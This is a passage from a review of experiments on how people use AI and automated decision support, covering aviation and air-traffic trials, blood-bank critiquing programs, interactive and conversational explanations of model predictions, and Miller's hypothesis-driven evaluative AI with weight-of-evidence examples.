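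Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also dim the air routes that pass through turbulence, or warn pilots about routes close to a developing storm. They did not test these ideas, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the offered routes and miss a better one.

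*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draws on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots and concludes that an early recommendation can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. The pilots are probably the same 30, so only the dispatchers add new evidence. A warning to "check the advice" may therefore not be enough, because a person whose view of the weather already matches the computer's will check the advice against that view.

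### Criticising the person's answer

A computer can avoid this problem by letting the person propose an answer first and then commenting on it. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that review a user's proposed decision, point out risks and suggest improvements or alternatives. These programs still make recommendations, but the user has already formed her own hypothesis when she sees them.

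Blood banks are a good setting for this approach. Before a transfusion, a technologist must find out which antibodies in a patient's blood might attack the donor's red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells that have known antigens, the markers that antibodies attack. If cells with a certain antigen do not react, she can usually rule out the antibody against it.

If cells with both antigens K and E react, cells with only E react, and cells with only K do not, the technologist can rule out the antibody against K. If she rules out the antibody against E instead, a critiquing program can immediately show her that all the cells carrying E reacted. Because the criticism addresses a specific step in her reasoning, she can check it against the test results. If the program only displayed "anti-E" at the start, she would have to find the relevant results herself.

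Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who had a critiquing program with technologists who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer patients' antibodies (*p* < 0.000005).

This is stronger statistical evidence of a benefit than the flight-planning trial provides, but it concerns a different question, whether a critic is better than no help at all. Testing whether criticism works better than an early recommendation would also require a group of technologists who saw the same program's answer before they started. An overall rate of misdiagnosis also doesn't show how people respond when the critic is wrong. A technologist who has already worked out an answer has some protection against a false criticism, but she may still give up a correct answer because of it.

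A critic also can't respond until the user has proposed something, and by then a pilot in an emergency may have lost valuable time. Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argues that much of the trouble with AI in aviation comes from designing it around recommendations, which give pilots a complete answer but ignore the rest of their decision process. The alternative is forward support, which helps pilots as they work towards a decision, rather than backward support, which makes them reason back from the system's answer. For example, a system could alert a pilot to worsening weather at an airport while the pilot is still deciding where to land.

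That would avoid presenting a final answer too early, but the system could still influence the pilot early in other ways. A system that chooses which airports to mention, or which weather changes deserve a warning, has already shaped the pilot's view of the situation. If it leaves out the best airport, there is no explicit recommendation for the pilot to question.

### A position error that users could see

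An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether an ecological display could help people find the fault behind bad advice. The display, adapted for air traffic controllers, shows which speeds and headings would bring two aircraft into conflict. The sixteen participants were students and staff who knew the display well, but none was a professional controller.

The participants supervised a program that gave advice about one aircraft at a time. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and if they did nothing, the program carried it out. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, an error that field studies have found in real equipment. The radar screen still showed the aircraft in the right place, but the conflict display used the broadcast position. Its wedge of forbidden headings therefore pointed to where the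 aircraft had been, and some dangerous headings looked safe. As a result, three of the four pieces of advice in each of these runs were wrong.

This display gave participants two sources that could contradict each other, unlike a display drawn entirely from a model's output. They could detect the fault by noticing that a wedge did not line up with any aircraft on the radar. This is hard in a crowded sky, because many wedges overlap, and beyond about 50 nautical miles the misalignment is too small to see.

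Half the participants therefore had an extra feature. Clicking on a wedge highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. Both groups could see the same data, but the feature made it easier to connect the two sources.

In more complex traffic, participants with highlighting more often identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with its position. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), and since the researchers tested many measures, it could easily be a false positive. In simple traffic, highlighting made no significant difference to diagnosis.

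Better diagnosis did not reliably lead to better decisions. The group with highlighting rejected more of the wrong advice, but not significantly more, and both groups often accepted it. Three people rejected nearly all of the wrong advice, one without highlighting and two with it. Those two worked mainly from the wedges to the aircraft. Most of the others started from the aircraft, which takes longer.

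Part of the explanation is that participants sometimes accepted advice without believing it. They could steer an aircraft themselves only after they had responded to advice about it. Many wanted control, so they clicked "accept", which was above "reject" on the screen, and then changed the aircraft's course. The number of accepted recommendations therefore overstates how many people the bad advice fooled. Some were fooled in a subtler way, because they noticed that something was wrong but thought that the aircraft was off to one side instead of further ahead. That would have made the advice inefficient but safe, so they accepted it, adjusted it slightly and ran into trouble later.

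The display also gave participants reasons to disagree with good advice, because it showed them other solutions that they might prefer. Participants with highlighting gave more instructions that changed only an aircraft's speed, perhaps because they could see more ways to solve the conflict. Both groups accepted most of the correct advice, so the display did not make people reject advice indiscriminately. But an organisation that wants operators to comply with a program's choice, for example to coordinate traffic over a large area, may find that a more informative display makes them less likely to do so.

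### Advice that resembles the controller's own solution

People may also accept advice because it is what they would have done anyway. In MUFASA, an earlier European project, sixteen controllers received recommendations that were replays of their own past solutions, disguised so they would not recognise them. Westin, Borst and colleagues write in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted these more often and more quickly than other advice.

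Westin and colleagues' own experiment was part of MAHALO, a project that ended in 2022 and asked whether machine-learned advice should match the controller's habits, explain itself, or both. In Italy and Sweden, 34 working controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised a program that recommended a change of heading for one of two aircraft. Each controller saw advice from three sources:

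- A personal model imitated the way that controller had solved the same conflicts.
- A group model imitated the controllers as a group.
- An optimised model ignored their habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers combined each source with three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added the diagram of conflicting speeds and headings, and the third also explained the solution in words, including the intended distance between the aircraft. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they built the personalised advice by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. The trial therefore tested personalised advice that such a model might give if it worked.

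*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, reports that controllers often preferred personalised advice, as expected, but in some cases responded better to group or optimised advice. More explanation had no strong effect overall.

A further analysis suggests why explanations may have had so little effect on average. Controllers differ in how much space they like to leave between aircraft. Those whose usual distance was close to the optimised model's target liked its advice as much or more when the display included an explanation, and they rated the advice more favourably than other controllers did. If the model aims for six nautical miles, for example, a controller who normally leaves six may be reassured by the explanation, while one who leaves nine learns that the model uses a margin she dislikes. Their reactions could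 cancel out in the average, even though both controllers learned something useful.

The experiment did not include deliberately faulty advice, so neither result shows that explanation helps controllers notice mistakes. CORDIS discusses this only as a thought experiment, and suggests that transparency should make people less willing to accept advice from a program that works badly. Lower acceptance would then be the right outcome, but it would count as a failure in a trial that measures success by acceptance or agreement.

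Personalised advice can also repeat the user's mistakes. If a controller habitually leaves too little room between aircraft, a model trained on her decisions will recommend too little room, and she will probably agree. Her agreement with the model is weak evidence that she is right, as is a doctor's agreement with a sepsis score that has learned from doctors' orders.

The MAHALO advice also influenced how controllers saw the problem. Each recommendation turned only one aircraft, although some controllers would have turned both slightly. CORDIS points out that a controller who receives advice has to understand the program's solution and compare it with her own, as well as devise one. She may therefore have more work to do. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its output without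 inspecting it first. Their caution was sensible, but it does not show that they would find errors in the advice.

### Order of presentation and form of display

The flight-planning trial gives mixed support for showing people a recommendation only after they have thought about the problem. Pilots in the request group could study the weather for as long as they liked before asking the computer for a route, and one looked at the radar and decided to go north before he asked. Yet on the Portland flight, the group took the computer's route as often as pilots who saw it at the start. On the San Antonio flight, three of them chose the bad route, compared with four in the automatic group.

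The larger difference was between pilots who had to build a route and pilots who could examine a finished one. Building a route leg by leg raised questions that examining a finished one did not. If those questions explain the difference, a delay before the recommendation will help only if people use it to work through the details, as a technologist does when ruling out antibodies one at a time, rather than merely guess an answer.

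No trial here varied the order of presentation and the form of the display independently. The sketching tool changed both what pilots did and whether they saw a proposal. The Delft and MAHALO experiments varied the display but always gave the advice before the person responded. A trial could settle which matters more by showing people the same advice before or after they work on the problem, with a plain or an informative display. For now, it is plausible that order matters more, mainly because the MAHALO displays had so little effect on controllers while a finished route had a large effect on pilots. But those studies measured different things in different jobs.

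There is also little evidence that these designs help most when the advice is wrong. Sketching fits that pattern, since it reduced poor choices on the San Antonio flight but increased inefficient ones on the Oakland flight. Highlighting helped the Delft participants diagnose a fault in complex traffic, but did not reliably stop them from accepting the resulting advice. MAHALO gave professionals advice from learned models but included no deliberate faults. The flight-planning trial gave professionals bad advice, but not from a learned model, and the Delft advice came from a script.

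### What the simulators leave out

Bad advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a system used at work. One of the four suggestions in the flight-planning trial was bad, as were six of the sixteen recommendations in the measured Delft runs. The Delft participants had also learned in training that position errors could occur. Someone who has received good advice every day for a year, with no warning that today's is wrong, may check it much less carefully. If they have stopped looking for faults, a display that helps people search for them might make no difference.

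Simulators can also make mistakes look more final than they are. In the flight-planning trial, a case ended when the pilot chose a route, and the researchers judged from the weather data whether it was a poor choice. On a real flight, the pilot would see the storms develop and could turn away. One pilot in the trial who chose a western route to San Antonio said that he might have to change it later. But a pilot who has already flown towards the gap between two storms has fewer safe ways out than at the start.

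On the job, pilots and controllers also work with other people. A dispatcher and a crew might catch each other's errors, and Layton and colleagues suggest having one review the other's plan. If both start from the same computer suggestion, though, the second check may add little. The MAHALO controllers did not have to talk to pilots by radio, which takes up much of a controller's attention. The simulator also paused after every response so that they could rate their understanding of the advice and their agreement with it. Answering these questions repeatedly could make controllers examine the next recommendation more carefully than they would during an ordinary shift.

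Finally, the advice in these trials did not adapt to participants' responses. Aerospace America, an aviation magazine, describes a route-planning program called Flyways that learns from dispatchers' decisions and prompts them for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion. Dispatchers tend to stick with familiar routes, and the program often suggests ones they would not have considered. It could learn to stop offering good routes that dispatchers reject because they are unfamiliar, and to offer more routes like the bad ones they accept without checking.

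## Experiments with interactive explanations of predictions

None of the professionals in the simulator trials could change a learned model's inputs and see how its recommendation changed. Participants in online experiments have been able to do this, though they usually had no training in the task beyond a few examples. These experiments have much larger samples, and researchers can measure separately whether participants understand the model, decide accurately, follow wrong advice and take longer. An interface can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

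### Learning how a model behaves

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 199 people could work out how an algorithm admitted students to a master's programme. The team had built the algorithm by fitting a linear model to the choices of two of the researchers, who had sorted 100 invented applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

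One group of participants saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The others saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions, in one of four interfaces. In the two interactive versions, they could change any of 15 attributes and see whether the decision changed, while in the two static versions they could only scroll through fixed profiles. One interactive and one static version also had a bar that showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

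Participants answered 12 quiz questions, such as whether a higher verbal or quantitative test score would help an applicant more. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so that participants could not answer simply by assuming that good grades help.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with bar | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
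| Interactive, no bar | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Static, with bar | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Static, no bar | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Changing the inputs took about four extra minutes and added between 1.5 and 1.8 correct answers, compared with less than one for the bar. This is good evidence that changing inputs teaches people how a model behaves, although even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong. Participants also seem to have had the interface available during the quiz, so some may have looked up answers instead of working them out. This matters little in practice because a doctor would have the interface available too.

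In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict, including after a small change to the input. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose, so it is worth having a computer do the calculation.

Trust in the admissions algorithm was about the same in all five groups. One participant thought it was reliable but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Participants did not have to decide on any applicants, so Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether people who understood the algorithm better would also have judged its decisions better.

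### Popular sliders and unchanged accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked people to make decisions in three tasks, with 1,296 participants in each. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short online biography.

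Linear models supplied the recommendations. The static explanation coloured the facts or words that mattered most to the model. The interactive explanation also let participants change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Some groups had these explanations only while training on five or six examples, others also had them during the test, and one group had no help at all.

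Half of the 20 test cases were out-of-distribution. For example, the models for defendants were trained only on people in their mid-twenties or older, and the defendants in these cases were younger.

Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. Sessions with interactive explanations also took longer, about 12 minutes instead of 7. Yet in both crime tasks, people who had them were more likely to call the assistance useful, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that the sliders worked.

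The researchers had hoped that people would notice when a case was too unfamiliar for the model to predict reliably. On familiar cases, people assisted by the model did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap shrank on unfamiliar cases, but this was a modest achievement. In the pretrial release task, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 55% and unaided people's from 61% to 56%, so both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the crime tasks, participants agreed less often with wrong predictions when the defendants were unfamiliar. The same was true of people who never saw the predictions, so the sliders can hardly explain it.

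An exit survey suggests one way sliders could mislead. In the reoffending task, people with interactive explanations more often named race and sex among the facts that had influenced them most. In the pretrial task, they more often named age and the type of offence, and less often previous convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome. Perhaps a fact seems more important to users once they have changed it and seen the effect. Liu and colleagues worry that such controls reinforce prejudice, though they call this analysis exploratory, and race did correlate with the recorded outcome in the reoffending data.

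Some people did not know what to do with the controls. In a pilot study with 15 participants, some ignored them and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Overlooking an obvious mistake

Users may not notice that a model is wrong even when they can see exactly why it is. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Participants could not change the model's inputs. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weights the model gave to each feature.

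The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment raised its predicted price by $700,000. Anyone who could see the model's weights had enough information to notice this.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of a simple two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

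The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the weights then did no harm. That experiment also dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's output, so it could not show why. The fourth experiment tested the suspicion directly. Some of its 800 participants were told in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the model more, and those who saw the weights did about as well as those who did not.

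A one-sentence warning helped more than showing users the full model. A working system would have to detect unusual cases automatically, and users would learn to ignore a warning that appeared too often. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest using a second model to detect outliers, but did not test one. Sliders might also help, because a user who added bathrooms one at a time would see the predicted price jump, though she would have to think of trying this first.

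On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done even better by accepting its estimates unchanged. This matters when users ask for control over a model's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Their forecasts improved because they relied more on the algorithm, which was more accurate than they were. The result doesn't show that their adjustments improved on the algorithm's forecasts.

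Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) compared several ways of presenting a risk score to people who made predictions about pretrial release and loans. Some presentations improved the predictions, but none led participants to rely more on the score when it was accurate and less when it was not.

### Questioning the model in a chat

Sliders and charts leave the user to decide what to look at, and a conversation might guide her. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, saw the recommendation of a model that was right 70% of the time, and then decided again. There were five groups:

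- The first group received only the recommendation.
- The second had a dashboard with five tools, including a what-if probe, a counterfactual and a chart of the most important features.
- The third used the same tools through a chat in which they chose questions from buttons.
- The fourth had a similar chat that also drew their attention to the three features they had given as reasons for their own decision.
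- The fifth typed questions freely to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which selected the tools and explained their results.

| Group | Final accuracy | Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the model was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
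| Chat about their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

If an interface helped people tell good advice from bad, both middle columns would rise. All four interfaces made people significantly less likely to keep their answer when they were right, and only the chat with buttons made them significantly more likely to switch when they were wrong. The differences in accuracy were not significant. The percentages in the middle columns are rough, because each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations and may have initially disagreed with just one or two of them.

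He and colleagues describe the result as over-reliance, and the GPT-4 group very often gave up correct answers. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, better than the average in any group, so favouring the model's recommendations was reasonable on this task. The explanations seem to have encouraged people to do this instead of helping them find the model's mistakes, and they added between 12 and 40 minutes to the task. If people can do no better than follow the model, a lender could tell them that without providing the explanations.

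Chat did not clearly improve understanding either. According to the paper's abstract, chat gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the planned test found no significant difference. People with the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse than the other groups that had explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the model, though they spent the most time on it. The chatbot group had only 61 members, and the researchers added it as a follow-up outside their registered plan. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. A newer one might give clearer explanations but might also be more persuasive when the recommendation is wrong.

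An earlier chat system, TalkToModel, had more encouraging results. Most participants preferred it to a dashboard and performed better with it. But their task was to answer questions about a model, much like Cheng's quiz, so the two findings are compatible. Chat may help people learn facts about a model without helping them judge its advice.

Many newer experiments measure something other than decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared chat with a graphical interface for industrial tasks and measured how willing participants said they would be to rely on the system in future. People might say they are more willing because the advice is good or because the system is pleasant to use. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared several explanations, including ordinary counterfactuals and ones that give a range of values. For the smoker in the heart example, an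 ordinary counterfactual would show that a blood pressure of 115 would change the prediction, and one with a range would show that any pressure up to 115 would change it. The study did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary counterfactuals improved understanding and trust.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how a zip works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people without technical training who used explanations of single predictions to understand a whole model. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

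A user with this illusion has little reason to examine the model further. If she has seen that five loan decisions depended mainly on income and credit history, she may feel that she knows how the model works and not ask how it treats an applicant with a high income and no credit history.

He and colleagues think the illusion explains why their participants followed so much wrong advice. Participants who felt they understood the system better did tend to over-rely on it more. But the researchers did not test whether participants' confidence fell when they had to explain the model, and people who trust computers may simply give high ratings to everything.

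Interactive explanations also don't always create this illusion. In Cheng's experiment, the interactive versions raised both quiz scores and self-rated understanding. The bar raised scores without significantly raising the ratings, perhaps because it made the algorithm look complicated. A designer could ask people to predict the model's output before they move a slider, so that each wrong guess shows them what they had not understood.

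### Whether the person can check the answer

Even someone who understands a model accurately may be unable to tell whether it is right about a particular case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they allow people to verify the recommendation. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and that description can be accurate even when the answer is wrong.

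Their best example is a maze. An AI system draws a route from the entrance to the exit. Following the line by eye is much quicker than searching the maze, and if the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, regardless of how the system found the route or how reliable it usually is.

Suppose a system draws a valid route through 60 of 100 solvable mazes, and a person working alone would solve 70. She can tell which 60 routes are right by following the drawn lines. If the other 40 mazes are not unusually hard for her, she solves them at her usual rate and finds another 28 routes, for a total of 88. This is complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either does alone. It occurs here even though the system is worse than she is.

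A drawn route can show that an exit is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another. If the system says that no route exists, it has nothing to draw. A drawn route can also stop being useful when the question changes slightly. If a user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them tells her very little, and Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest route to each.

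Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend within two years, and a display shows that his five previous crimes contributed most to the prediction. The judge moves a slider and finds that the prediction would change if he had only one previous crime. She has learned something about the model, but she can't learn from the display whether he will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet and two men with identical records may behave differently. It is worth checking that the record really lists five crimes, but the prediction could still be wrong if it does.

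Liu and colleagues' pretrial data include only defendants whom a court had released, since nobody knows what the others would have done. For the same reason, a judge who detains someone because of a wrong prediction may never find out that it was wrong.

An explanation can sometimes expose a bad recommendation without proving what the right one is. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps much, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to go back to the scan and make the diagnosis herself.

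To support their argument, they list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. By their count, the explanations in 24 tests did not let people verify the answer, and none of these tests clearly produced complementary performance. In three of the 24, people and model together did beat either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence. The explanations in the other five tests did let people verify the answer, and all five tests produced complementary performance. These five include the maze task and several kinds of question answering, and two of them used interactive explanations.

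The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they judged which explanations people could verify, and five successes are few. Their argument doesn't depend on the count, however, and it fits the other results well. Cheng's sliders showed people how the algorithm behaved, so people who had them did better on a quiz about it. Liu's sliders also showed how the algorithm behaved, but the test was about defendants. The argument also helps explain the red warning about bathrooms, which directed people to something they could judge from their own knowledge of apartments.

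Fok and Weld's argument is about single decisions. They accept that explanations may help people who debug or audit a model, and Cheng's result is encouraging for that use. An auditor checking whether an admissions algorithm penalises a certain kind of applicant needs to know how it responds to changes in its inputs, and doesn't need to know whether it is right about any particular person.

### Experts with more time

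A defender of interactive explanations could object that these experiments tested the wrong people. Someone who has never worked in a court can't know whether a missed hearing matters more than a drug charge. Online workers also have little reason to try hard. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its participants often did not read the explanations in detail.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification depends on knowledge. An expert can check things that a novice can't; a radiologist, for example, knows where the lung ends. Liu and colleagues mention a study of quiz players in which novices trusted an AI system more than experts did when it displayed visual explanations. Professionals also have their own hypotheses, so they might know better than Liu's pilot participants what to do with a slider.

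Longer use could also help. A person can learn in ten minutes how a model responds to age, but to learn that it predicts poorly for young defendants, she would have to see many cases and their outcomes. Where outcomes are known quickly, as in weather forecasting, what-if probes might gradually teach people when to distrust a model. None of these online experiments lasted long enough to test this.

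Still, expertise doesn't remove the difficulty with predictions that nobody can check. A judge with twenty years' experience cannot see the future, and she has had feedback only on the people she released. Lack of effort is also a poor explanation for some of the results. Participants in He's study had to look at two or more explanations in each chat, and the group that spent the most time resisted wrong advice the least. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants could evidently see the information about the apartment's bathrooms, and needed only a reminder to take it into account. Cheng did not find that the benefit of her interfaces depended on education or technical knowledge, although this result concerns understanding rather than decisions.

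The online tasks also leave out the chance to gather more evidence, which may matter more. Participants had to judge each case from fixed information, so a probe could only make them more or less inclined to accept the recommendation. The gynaecologist, by contrast, can order the missing blood test if her probes show that its result could change the recommendation. The probes show her which evidence about the patient is worth getting, although they don't verify the recommendation. An experiment that let people pay for one more fact before deciding could measure whether sliders help them choose the right one.

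## Showing evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

In the experiments with sliders and chat, people questioned an answer that the model had already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) would rather withhold the answer. He describes two imaginary friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and gives evidence for and against that option and any alternative, but never offers an answer. At one talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence.

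Most decision software works like Bluster. Miller calls the alternative, software that works like Prudence, hypothesis-driven decision support or evaluative AI.

### The case for withholding the answer

Miller's first premise is that recommendations take control away from the decision-maker. If our gynaecologist suspects a benign cyst that has bled, a program that reports only a risk of cancer does not help her test that idea. A counterfactual could show her why the model did not favour another option, but not the evidence for that option. Miller thinks that the person responsible for a decision should choose which possibilities to examine, and when. This is partly a view about responsibility, so experiments that measure accuracy cannot settle it.

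Miller also argues that people fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it. The pilots who found one defect in their own western route and went back to the computer's eastern one fit this description. He blames fixation for many poor decisions, whether people fixate on the recommendation or cling to their own first idea and dismiss good advice. Withholding the recommendation does not stop people from clinging to their own idea.

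The third premise is about how people reason. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term abduction for forming hypotheses to explain a surprising observation and judging which is most plausible. For example, a doctor notices an odd symptom, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that supports some and rules out others, and accepts the best explanation until something new turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed a similar account, the data/frame theory, by studying expert decision-makers. A frame is a person's working account of a situation. She uses it to decide which data to look for, then adjusts or drops it based on what she finds. Klein's experts used intuition to reach a few likely options and then examined them one by one.

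Miller wants software to help this doctor with her hypotheses about the patient, whereas ordinary explanations help her with hypotheses about the model. He concludes that the software should give evidence on any option she raises and let her compare any two.

He sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

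The argument is weakest where it moves from how people reason to what would help them reason better. Flach wanted displays to change how people think about a problem, and a tool that follows their habits may also preserve their mistakes. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports showing people contrary evidence, but it gives much less reason to show them several options at once.

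Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale or in a hurry. He also expects his design to take more effort and be less popular, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The design also doesn't help with values. The gynaecologist might learn from it how well the findings fit cancer, but not how her patient weighs a missed cancer against unnecessary surgery.

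### How much a finding should count

One way to measure evidence is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good developed. The weight of a finding *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)].

The fraction is how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference.

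Suppose the gynaecologist puts the probability of cancer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), then learns of a finding that is three times as likely with cancer as without it. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, so the probability becomes 0.75/1.75, or 43%. In natural logarithms of the odds, she starts at −1.39, adds a weight of 1.10 for the finding and arrives at −0.29. The finding more than doubles the probability of cancer, but the tumour is still more likely to be benign.

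When there are several hypotheses, "not *h*" means any of them except *h*. Suppose the finding is blood flow in a solid part of the tumour, and she considers three explanations. The figures are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the finding if true | Weight of the finding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20% | 60% | +1.10 | 43% |
| Cyst that has bled | 50% | 5% | −2.32 | 9% |
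| Benign solid tumour | 30% | 45% | +0.78 | 48% |

A display could give each finding a bar that extends right when the finding supports the selected hypothesis and left when it counts against it. With "cancer" selected, the bar for blood flow extends 1.10 to the right. If she switches to "cyst that has bled", it extends 2.32 to the left, and the bars for her other findings change too. She could also compare cancer with a benign solid tumour alone. The weight of the blood-flow finding then falls to log(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, so it hardly separates the two, and she needs another test.

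The bars can also mislead her. Cancer has the longest bar on the right, yet a benign solid tumour is more probable, because the bars leave out how common each condition was beforehand. A designer has to show these starting probabilities too. Adding up bars also assumes that the findings are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If two measurements always occur together and each has a ratio of three, adding both would raise the probability of cancer from 20% to 69%, but the correct figure is 43%, the same as for one measurement alone.

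Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, suggest letting experts scale the weight of each piece of evidence by its importance. A dermatologist could set the weight of dense hair in an image to zero, because hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis. This would remove a false cue that the model had learned, but she could just as easily remove a valid cue that she found inconvenient.

### Evidence for every option

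Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price the evidence referred to. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, without the prediction.

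| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and the result, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better scores than both other groups and took no longer, at about 18 minutes.

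Hiding the prediction was not enough by itself, because people who saw evidence without knowing what it was evidence for often relied on their own ideas about houses and so rejected right and wrong predictions alike. The hypothesis-driven group was more selective. They agreed with wrong predictions much less often than people who saw the prediction, and disagreed with right ones only somewhat more often.

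However, only that group saw evidence about all three prices, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra information rather than the missing recommendation. A fourth group that saw both the prediction and the evidence for every price would have separated the two explanations.

Le and colleagues also chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which made rejecting its predictions unusually useful. If people behaved the same way with a better model, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then picked the right price, the hypothesis-driven display would produce more correct answers than showing predictions only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw its predictions would get about four more houses right in every hundred. Average scores were also poor in all three groups, worse than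 the 0.25 that someone would have scored by putting 50% on a favourite price for every house.

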